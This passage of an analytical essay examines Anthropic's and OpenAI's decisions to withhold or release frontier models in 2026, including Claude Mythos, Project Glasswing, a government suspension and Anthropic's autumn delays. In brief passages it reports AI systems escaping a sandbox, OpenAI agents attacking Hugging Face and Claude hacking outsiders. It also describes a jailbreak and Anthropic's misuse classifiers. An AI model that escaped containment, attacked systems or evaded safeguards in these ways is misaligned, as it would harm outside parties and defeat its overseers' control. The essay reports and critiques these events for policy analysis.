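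Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially. It also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has more reason than a non-profit to stay on good terms with the companies that make it. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

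### From near the frontier to the front

As Anthropic's position has strengthened, it has gained influence but also become more willing to advance AI capabilities, which is the other side of the tension Amodei admits. Zarkesh, who joined in October 2024, describes three stages in the company's strategy. At first it was unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, as desirable.

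The reason Anthropic gave for holding back the first Claude belongs to the second stage. In September 2026, Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race.

Zarkesh argues, without accusing Anthropic's leaders of bad faith, that employees who believe their company is more likely than others to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh found that any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind had to meet a very high bar. People at Anthropic also have a reason to think badly of their competitors, because the more they trust OpenAI, the harder it is to defend their own acceleration. Zarkesh thinks the resulting suspicion of OpenAI and of China has made cooperation harder.

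According to the letter, Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. The letter says it has also helped Chinese developers, who can improve their models by distillation, or training them on the output of a stronger one. The letter also praises Anthropic for setting precedents on transparency, publishing valuable safety research and accepting outside evaluators at some disadvantage to itself. Zarkesh is in a good position to describe how people inside the company think, but less so to judge whether OpenAI and Google would have gone more slowly without Anthropic. Those two companies had plenty of reason to compete with each other.

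A company can raise everyone's safety standards and still leave the world less prepared if it also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. Suppose that without Anthropic, these systems would arrive in ten years. With Anthropic in the lead, other developers do 20 percent more safety work each year, but the systems arrive in seven. The developers then finish with the equivalent of 8.4 years of work instead of ten. They would have to do about 43 percent more each year to reach ten. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

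Amodei's answer is that some years are more useful than others. He argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, since studying the models of the time to solve today's problems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, the early years lost to competition would have been of little use, and slowing down now is what matters. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company decided in November to pause the general release of new advanced models, which fits his view.

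The argument depends on being able to slow down when necessary. Amodei says that since about the summer of 2026, AI's growing ability to build its successors has made progress drastically faster, at Anthropic and elsewhere. A company that helped the field reach this stage sooner also gave governments and competitors less time to agree on how to slow it. The years that were poor for technical research might still have been useful for reaching that agreement.

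Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while also racing to the top, and that it encourages others to do both. He thinks this would be worthwhile only if the "top" were safe enough, and he considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate. He also uses Amodei's footnote to argue that if a company can influence others from second place, Anthropic needs to show that the extra influence from leading is worth the extra speed. Amodei doesn't estimate either.

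More broadly, Amodei argues that Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its record vindicates the strategy, because it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. Mowshowitz only partly accepts the claim about Anthropic's record, saying that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires sacrifice and sometimes does not.

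OpenAI has meanwhile given Anthropic an example to follow. In the autumn of 2026 it published its models' perplexity (their error in predicting text), which frontier companies normally guard. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, because competitors could use such figures to agree on a common pace, and OpenAI published its own with no assurance that they would do the same. Zarkesh also suspects that an agreement based on perplexity might suit OpenAI commercially. If the race to the top influences Anthropic as well as its competitors, Anthropic should feel some pressure to respond, even though it distrusts OpenAI.

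### Broken assurances

Anthropic has also been accused of going back on its word about matters other than its position in the race. In another part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the February 2026 revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some people who had discussed the policy with Anthropic employees in earlier years had not thought its commitments depended on what other companies did.

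Anthropic replies that it always intended the RSP to be "a living document". In earlier versions, it allowed for revision and warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not accept similar ones. The company also says that keeping the old structure would have tempted it to define the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, and that openly changing the policy was more honest.

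Anthropic has the better case on the policy's wording, since a reader could have found the warning there. But the race to the top also depends on the company's reputation among job candidates, few of whom study a safety policy's escape clauses before accepting a job. Amodei's recruits chose Anthropic because they had heard of a responsible practice. If the company later drops that practice, future candidates have less reason to prefer it for a similar promise, and its competitors have less reason to match one.

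## Claude Mythos and the delays of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, because hackers could use it to break into computer networks. This was the company's most important decision to withhold a model since 2022, and a footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026) makes clear that the RSP did not require it. Under the policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Cyberattacks, its main concern, fell outside those categories. The decision is therefore evidence about the company's judgment more than about its rules, and Anthropic could reverse it without breaking a promise.

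### What Anthropic knew in April

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on February 24. Anthropic had first spent 24 hours checking the model's alignment because it feared the model might damage the company's systems. It had never run such a check before using a model internally.

In tests, Mythos Preview found zero-day vulnerabilities, or flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers, and worked out how to exploit them without human help. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and could have let an attacker crash many of the machines running it. The model's ability to find and exploit such flaws came from general training in coding, reasoning and working independently, without specific training in security. Any rival that improved its models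 in those general skills could therefore expect them to gain the same ability.

Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. The warning caused panic among executives and government officials, according to *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (The Straits Times, 2026). Some independent observers thought the restriction was justified, including the software developer Simon Willison, whose 2026 piece is titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

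### What the partners fixed

Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model.

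Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Progress there was much slower.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, as of May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
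| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some that Anthropic reported without a full check because the projects asked for them.)

Nine out of ten flaws that reviewers checked were real, but more than a third were less serious than the model had estimated. If the unchecked ones are similar, the projects contained nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and their maintainers had patched about 2 percent of them. Anthropic expected more patches soon, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and its count probably missed some patches that maintainers had made quietly. But it also described a shortage of people to fix the flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

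Project Glasswing tested in practice the idea that Landolt and colleagues modeled, giving defenders a new model before attackers get it. Mythos Preview sped up finding vulnerabilities far more than fixing them. Mozilla had enough staff to use its early access to make its browser safer within weeks. Volunteer maintainers with a backlog of bug reports lacked that staff, and might have gained more from extra help than from a better model.

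### The public version and the lost lead

On June 2, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also said that general release would need very strong safeguards, which the company had "yet to develop". One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the same underlying model, to everyone.

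The two announcements are hard to reconcile, but the design of Fable 5 partly explains them. On June 2 Anthropic wanted safeguards that were strong but also precise enough to stop an attacker without stopping a defender who asks similar questions. It largely gave up on precision for Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the system sent risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic knew this would affect some legitimate work. Partners in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Outside testers had also been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, so Anthropic must have known on June 2 that a release was close.

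The delay ended because there was now a way to block dangerous requests, not because the world's software had been repaired. Most of the open-source flaws were probably still there on June 9.

In October, Amodei listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized the company over a leaked proposal for an AI safety law. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The public launch came three and a half months after the first internal use. But developers test every new model before selling it, and OpenAI took more than six months to do this for GPT-4. If Anthropic would otherwise have launched Mythos on April 7, when it published its safety tests, withholding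 the model delayed the launch by nine weeks.

Anthropic kept at least part of its lead during that time. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by the time Fable 5 came out, but Anthropic said that Fable 5 beat the competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark. According to Axios, OpenAI also restricted its models with strong cyber skills, giving unrestricted access only to vetted researchers, governments and companies. OpenAI had foreseen in 2025, a year before Mythos, that it would limit some models to trusted users, so it was not simply copying Anthropic.

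Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. In October it said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 arrived at least six weeks before the early end of that range, though one model coming close in one skill does not fulfill the whole prediction. Defenders had at most about six months between the announcement of Mythos and the arrival of another developer's model that nearly equaled it in this skill.

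### Ordered off the market

On the evening of June 12, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it shut off both models for everyone. It restored them on July 1.

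Anthropic did not choose the June withdrawal, so it differs from the withholding of GPT-2 and the first Claude. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. The withdrawal therefore cannot count as one of the company's sacrifices for safety, and Amodei rightly leaves it out of his account of a delay from February to June.

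It also put Anthropic in the position of arguing against withholding a model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the trick was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws exposed this way were minor and already known, and Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find such flaws without any trick. It added that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases.

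Anthropic's argument is sound if it described the evidence accurately, but outsiders could not check this. Like OpenAI with gpt-oss, the company had compared the risk its model added with what was already available. That comparison was fair for this jailbreak but would not show how much damage a broader jailbreak could do, and Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. It relied on monitoring to catch such a jailbreak, so it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

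The end of the order did little to settle who was right. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department. The company promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. By the end of June, the timing of a frontier model's public release no longer depended only on its developer's view of the danger.

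### Marketing, or a private gatekeeper?

Amodei concedes that Anthropic's warnings get it "accused of hype", and announcing that a model was too powerful to sell was bound to draw the same accusation. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) described Mythos as "supposedly" so good that Anthropic would not release it, but did not say whether this was true. Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* recalled GPT-2, which many people thought OpenAI had been overcautious in withholding.

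The comparison with GPT-2 favors Anthropic on the evidence of danger.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | First Claude, 2022 | Mythos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger before release | Convincing fake articles | None published | Attacks on unknown flaws in major software |
| Use of the delay | Research on misuse, bias and detection | Safety research inside Anthropic | Partners repaired software while Anthropic built safeguards |
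| Outsiders with access to the withheld model | A few research partners | None known | About 50 organizations, with 150 more chosen in June |
| When a rival came close | About six months after the announcement | OpenAI already had a similar chatbot | Within about six months of the announcement, in one skill |

In 2019, OpenAI had to guess whether propagandists would want GPT-2's output, whereas criminals were already known to want to break into computers. The claim about Mythos was also easier to check, because other people can test whether a software flaw exists. Mozilla's engineers accepted 271 flaws as real and fixed them, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. The announcement did serve as an advertisement, and in April Anthropic had not yet said how many of the flaws it had validated.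 But once outsiders had confirmed so many of them, it became hard to argue that Anthropic had invented the danger to sell the model.

OpenAI kept withholding the full GPT-2 for ten weeks after the Brown students had published a copy. Anthropic opened its model at least several months before it reported a near-equal elsewhere, so its delay came while withholding could still achieve something. Publicity probably shortened that period by encouraging imitators, as it had with GPT-3, but Anthropic could not warn defenders about Mythos without also telling rivals what was possible. The skill came from ordinary improvements in coding, so rivals would likely have found it before long anyway, and the warning was worth giving even though it informed them.

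None of this shows that withholding Mythos prevented an attack, because nobody knows what would have happened after an immediate release. The same is true of GPT-2, but with Mythos some of the benefit doesn't depend on the answer. Once a user installs the repaired Firefox, an attacker cannot use those 271 flaws, however capable the attacker's model is.

Other critics accepted the danger but questioned why Anthropic should choose who gets protection. Catalaize's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the Security Reset in AI* described the partners, which included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as a "defensive cartel". A company in the program can make its products safer than an outside competitor's, and everyone outside has to wait. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June it had chosen only about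 200.

Anthropic's criteria were at least defensible. It required good security from each partner, and it estimated that for most of the June group, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also made access less dependent on invitation over time. On October 6, it opened a three-level access program that security professionals can apply to, according to the main page for *Project Glasswing* (2026).

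The alternative is for a government to decide who gets access, as the US government did for a few days in June. In the last full week of the month, Bove reports, US officials let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 organizations, all of them American companies or federal agencies. Foreign partners whose software Anthropic considered just as important had to wait. A public body would have a better claim than a company to make such decisions, provided it published its criteria and let rejected organizations appeal. Anthropic had asked for such a process, but the June order did not provide one.

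### The autumn delays

Anthropic had delayed Mythos because of that model's own capabilities, but in September Amodei called for slowing the whole field. *We Must Pace the Frontier* cited the growing use of AI to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

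Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, with oversight from embedded evaluators, but he did not propose that they stop training models. He thought democratic governments would have to help companies agree on a common pace. He wrote that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research.

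On November 30, Amodei published the second essay, in which he described Anthropic acting without waiting for the others. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describe three delays.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | To secure the weights and improve alignment |
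| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | To keep users from getting dangerous help |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable | 14 days after training | To slow recursive self-improvement |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Misuse classifiers are programs that detect dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including senior leaders of its capabilities research. Dozens of others had moved earlier.

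Only the pause on releases is withholding in the usual sense. As with Mythos, Anthropic had models it could have sold but waited for better safeguards. The 14-day wait keeps the company's own researchers from using a model for one purpose, which is similar to how OpenAI suspended its staff's access to a long-running model in the summer. But OpenAI had first found misbehavior, while Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its delays.

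None of the three delays has a published test for when it should end or be extended. Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not said publicly what progress would be enough. It calls the 14-day wait an experiment.

### Six weeks for the company, three days for the world

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description for Anthropic, since the delay would use up almost half of its lead if that lead were three months.

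The benefit to everyone else may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project used the group's model of AI progress to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The company's research continues during the delay, so its next training run starts late but with better methods.

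Lifland thought more highly of the 14-day wait. He estimated that if Anthropic kept it up throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimated would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five.

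These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Amodei says that gaining a year could greatly reduce the risk, but if the forecasts are roughly right, even the wait he wants Congress to impose on everyone would gain less than half of that. The rest would have to come from the other rules he proposes or from an agreement with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

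The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and the point where Anthropic could no longer stop its own AI. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down when he should stop the car.

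Häggström's figure of 84 days is probably too generous to Anthropic, as he suspects, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, which may be one reason Lifland's figures are lower. Häggström's figure also leaves out the release pause and the transfer of staff, whose effects are harder to count in days.

Häggström's main complaint is that Amodei supports longer waits but will not adopt them unless competitors must do the same. Häggström holds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Amodei rejects the premise, believing that developers can build AI safely. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first.

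So the two disagree mostly about how likely disaster is, but also about what a company can achieve alone. If rivals are only a few months behind and ignore Anthropic's example, then stopping gains the world a few months at most, for the same reason that holding back Claude in 2022 gained so little. Häggström wants the company to stop and raise the alarm, which could gain much more if governments or competitors responded. Nobody has tried this, and the response to smaller sacrifices is poor evidence of whether it would work. A six-week delay gives a government little reason to act, and is much smaller news than a leading company shutting down its own research would be.

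Mowshowitz criticizes the assumption behind the delays. He thinks Amodei must believe that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks very small, since nothing else would justify racing, but that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. If the same is true of the next ones, six weeks of securing weights and improving classifiers is worthwhile. But if a much more capable model could get past any safeguard Anthropic now knows how to build, the company needs a discovery, and it can't count on making one by January.

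He also warns that Anthropic sometimes does the right or the wrong thing because somebody has forced it to, and that outsiders may not notice. The withdrawal in June was obviously forced. But a company that had just been ordered to withdraw a model might also delay its next release because it expected another order, and to outsiders that delay would look the same as caution.

### Was there nothing to learn in 2023?

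Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, and he compares the models of that time to bacteria. They could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so in his view developers would have had nothing useful to do with extra time.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision in 2022 to keep the first Claude for safety research. In February 2026, Amodei still counted the few months that the delay probably gained as a benefit to the world. If a slowdown in 2023 would have been useless, it is not obvious how those months helped.

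One possible answer is that withholding Claude disrupted little, because Anthropic kept working while it waited, whereas an industry-wide pause would have stopped useful projects everywhere. That explains why a company might withhold its own model and oppose a wider pause, but it doesn't explain how the world gained from the withholding.

A better answer is that Anthropic was trying to prevent a race, and the benefit would come later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI needs four years to become capable enough for researchers to learn much about alignment from it, and two more to become dangerous. Starting three months later delays both dates by three months, so researchers still have two years with the informative models. Slowing down in the second period, so that it lasts three years, gives them another year with those models, when the time is most useful. On these numbers, Amodei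 is right to prefer a slowdown now.

But the length of the second period may depend on what happens in the first. If an early frenzy attracts so much money and so many competitors that the second period shrinks from three years to two, preventing the frenzy saves a year of the most useful time, even if nobody learns anything from the early models. Such a frenzy would be close to the arms race that Amodei says he feared in 2022. The same argument was also a reason to slow down in 2023, when that race was a few months old and much less money depended on it.

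Time can be used for public deliberation about AI as well as technical research, and Amodei wrote in the September essay that more time for such deliberation "is surely a good thing". The public could have begun deliberating in 2023 with the models it had then.

Amodei's claim about bacteria concerns alignment, not misuse, which OpenAI was already studying among GPT-3's customers. It still conflicts with OpenAI's view that progress is continuous, and with the example of InstructGPT, which came out of early safety research and was useful immediately. Amodei could take the middle position that the models of 2022 taught researchers enough to justify Anthropic's work on them but too little to justify slowing everyone down. But if the comparison with bacteria is accurate, Anthropic had little reason to build the first Claude for safety research.

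## Lesson or rationalization: the test of commercial pressure

OpenAI concluded from its history that it should release models early, and Anthropic concluded that it should compete at the frontier. Both conclusions have been very profitable, but that does not make them false. A drug company also profits when its drug works, but if it publishes its trial data, anyone can check whether the drug works, regardless of who profits.

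A company's motive matters when outsiders can't check its claims. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what it expected Claude to earn in 2022, and OpenAI has not revealed the danger thresholds it used for gpt-oss. The more readily a company would make such a claim if it were false, the less reason outsiders have to believe it.

Suppose a release policy has an even chance of being safe. A reviewer with no stake approves 80 percent of safe policies and 20 percent of unsafe ones, so the reviewer's approval raises the chance of safety from 50 to 80 percent. A company that earns money from the policy might approve 95 percent of safe policies and 70 percent of unsafe ones, so its approval raises the chance only to about 58 percent. But if the company rejects the policy, the chance that it is unsafe is about 86 percent, compared with 80 percent after a rejection by the reviewer. This is a reason to discount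 OpenAI's reassurances about releasing models and to give extra weight to the forecast it published with GPT-4 that a longer wait would have reduced racing.

A company can be honest and still be too easily convinced by reasons that suit its business. Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, argues that Anthropic feels free to pursue its business interests aggressively because it believes in its own commitment to safety.

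Five questions help to tell a lesson from a rationalization:

- Did the company state the lesson before money depended on it?
- Could any outcome have counted against it?
- Has the company acted on it at a cost?
- Did practice change when the evidence did?
- Do informed people without a stake agree?

### The money and the releases

| Date | Funding | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI sets up a for-profit arm | It has just withheld the full GPT-2 |
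| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | OpenAI has published two of GPT-2's four sizes |
| June 2020 | OpenAI launches its first commercial product | It offers GPT-3 through an API and keeps the weights |
| Spring and summer 2022 | FTX invests $500 million in Anthropic | Anthropic holds back Claude |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| Spring 2023 | Anthropic seeks billions from investors | It launches Claude |
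| May and June 2026 | Anthropic raises $65 billion and files for a share sale | It releases Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic sells shares to the public | It releases Fable 5.2, then pauses general releases of new frontier models |

OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, but it was already looking for investors while it withheld GPT-2.

Anthropic started with money from people who worried about AI. Perrigo names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among its earliest funders. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Amodei telling Fortune that at the start "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency company, invested $500 million at about the time Anthropic was training the first Claude, so Anthropic could afford to keep a product off the market.

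FTX collapsed in the month that ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic kept FTX's investment but lost a rich backer who shared its concerns, and four months later it launched Claude. Amodei attributes the timing to the race that ChatGPT had started. The need for new investors would explain it equally well, and both could easily have played a part.

TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. In its pitch to investors, Anthropic described a future model ten times as capable as the best then available, and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. A month earlier, it had told the public that it did not want to speed up progress in AI. The two statements can both be true, since a company can regret a race and still plan to win it, but they gave investors and the public different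 impressions of Anthropic.

### Which came first?

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, the first reason it gave was revenue. In 2022, after almost two years of sales, it published its argument that deploying models teaches a developer how to make them safer. It published a general version of that argument in 2023.

Brundage says GPT-2's staged release was already a form of iterative deployment. If he is right, OpenAI was practicing the idea a year before it had anything to sell, which would make its record look better. But OpenAI treats GPT-2 as an example of thinking it has outgrown, and so gives up its best evidence that it learned the lesson before it had revenue.

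Amodei says the race to the top led to Anthropic's founding, but he said so in 2026, years later. The Responsible Scaling Policy, the first big attempt to lead by example, came six months after Claude went on sale. Before it had customers, Anthropic acted on a different lesson, that a developer should keep a model private while the model is well ahead of everyone else's. It stopped following that lesson within about a year of launching Claude.

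### What would count against each doctrine?

OpenAI saw no serious misuse of GPT-2 and later described its caution as outsized. It found a lot of misuse of GPT-3 and concluded that deployment had taught it things it could not have predicted. When its long-running model escaped from a sandbox in 2026, OpenAI said the episode had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. It thus counted both uneventful and troubled releases in favor of releasing models.

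An observation can support a theory only if its absence would have weakened the theory. Suppose OpenAI is 60 percent confident in its doctrine, thinks a failure is as likely as not, and would become 70 percent confident if one occurred. Its confidence must then drop to 50 percent if no failure occurs, because its confidence today has to equal the average confidence it expects to have afterward.

OpenAI has a partial answer. Its doctrine implies that mild failures come before serious ones and that fixes carry over to the next model. A catastrophe without warning, or a new model that repeated its predecessor's failures, would be evidence against this. Astra could have tried to reach the same decoys as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it left them alone, which supports the doctrine. However, OpenAI has not said how many failures of this kind would make it stop releasing models.

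Anthropic can also fit its theory to whatever its rivals do. It can say the race to the top is working if they copy its practices, or that it needs a bigger lead or a law if they do not. Amodei says the company would stop if it concluded that nobody can build AI safely. In 2024 he told Perrigo that if aligning AI with human values proved nearly impossible, he would want Anthropic to gather "very strong evidence" and take it to the government. He gave no test that outsiders could apply in either case.

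Jack Clark told Perrigo, more boldly, that Anthropic would show in business that "a safer technology makes more money". That could turn out to be false, but the evidence for it so far is moderately good. Kahn reports that Salesforce's customers in finance and health care pushed it toward Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. But other customers, such as the design company Figma, chose Claude mainly because it wrote better code.

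But the more Clark's bet succeeds, the less Anthropic can claim to have sacrificed, because a company that cared only about profit would also invest in safety if it sold. Anthropic can fairly say that some of its safety work paid for itself and that other work lost money, but it cannot claim both about the same decision.

### Nine steps and nine sacrifices

The fullest public argument about what Anthropic has given up began in October 2026, when a draft AI safety law that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked. The draft would have overridden parts of state law and required the Commerce Department to ask a court before blocking a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role by saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand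 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. It looked to him as if Anthropic had chosen to put business interests first. Anthropic had lost two models for almost three weeks under the June order, so it had both a principled and a financial reason to want a court involved.

Cimino's statement did not satisfy Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who listed nine things Anthropic had done that he thought it would condemn in a rival. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the list. Four items concerned the business: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending to speed up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26 percent of AI development tasks. Two concerned its rules: Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to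 slow down or stop, and had written a second, weaker framework with no binding provisions on internal use of its models.

The last three concerned its dealings with Washington: the draft bill, a comment after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, but it later backed away from that explanation.

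Amodei replied on October 21 by listing nine decisions of his own that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. He called the first four items on Calvin's list ordinary business that predated his September call to slow down, and defended the changes to the rules as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the other three better.

| Decision on Amodei's list | What outsiders can confirm | What only Anthropic can estimate |
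|---|---|---|
| Delaying Mythos | The dates and the restricted access | How much of its lead it lost |
| Strict biological safeguards | Fable 5 diverted risky questions to a weaker model | How many customers this drove away |
| Helping to pass California's SB 53 | White House displeasure, reported in 2025 | Lost business |
| Supporting export controls on AI chips | A clash with Nvidia's chief executive | Lost business |
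| Clashing with the Department of War | A public standoff | The full cost |
| Not selling to companies based in China | The policy | What those companies would have spent |
| Publishing long risk reports and system cards | The documents | Any help they gave to rivals |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | The document | Whether it cost anything |
| Giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | The market value of the shares | Very little |

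The political damage has the best support, because other people reported it before Amodei used it in an argument. In December 2025 Kahn described the administration's anger at Anthropic's support for SB 53 and noted Amodei's absence from a White House dinner for technology executives that September. The stock is the easiest item to value. If Amodei meant 5 percent of the whole company, the shares were worth about $75 billion at the valuation Anthropic reached a month later.

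Claims about the cost of delaying Mythos are mostly unsupported, because the cost depends on when Anthropic would otherwise have launched the model and what rivals would have done. According to Constantin, Amodei also said that competitors sometimes use Anthropic's biological safeguards against it when selling their own models. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many sales Anthropic lost.

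Some of the decisions also brought benefits. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Nvidia still bought Anthropic shares in November despite their clash. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions had substantial downsides for Anthropic, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The sacrifices may have been large in dollars, but they evidently did not prevent sevenfold growth. Nine examples chosen by the chief executive also cannot show how often Anthropic faced such a choice and chose the revenue, as it did when it restored zero data retention for its business customers.

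Amodei's reply is weakest on the first four items. He calls them ordinary business, which does not answer Calvin's point that Anthropic would see the same steps as racing if OpenAI took them.

OpenAI's doctrine is harder to test by what the company gives up to follow it, because following it usually makes money too. The exceptions are the times when OpenAI held back, such as the six months before GPT-4 and the two-week pause in some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. On September 12, 2026, Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because concerns about AI safety made it an ill-advised time. This may be a third exception, and could be the company's largest sacrifice so far. But investors were then worried about rising interest rates and wanted profits sooner, so OpenAI may also have had financial reasons to wait.

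### A call to slow down, and a new model

In an essay published the same day, Amodei wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI. Within a week, Reuters, citing three unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

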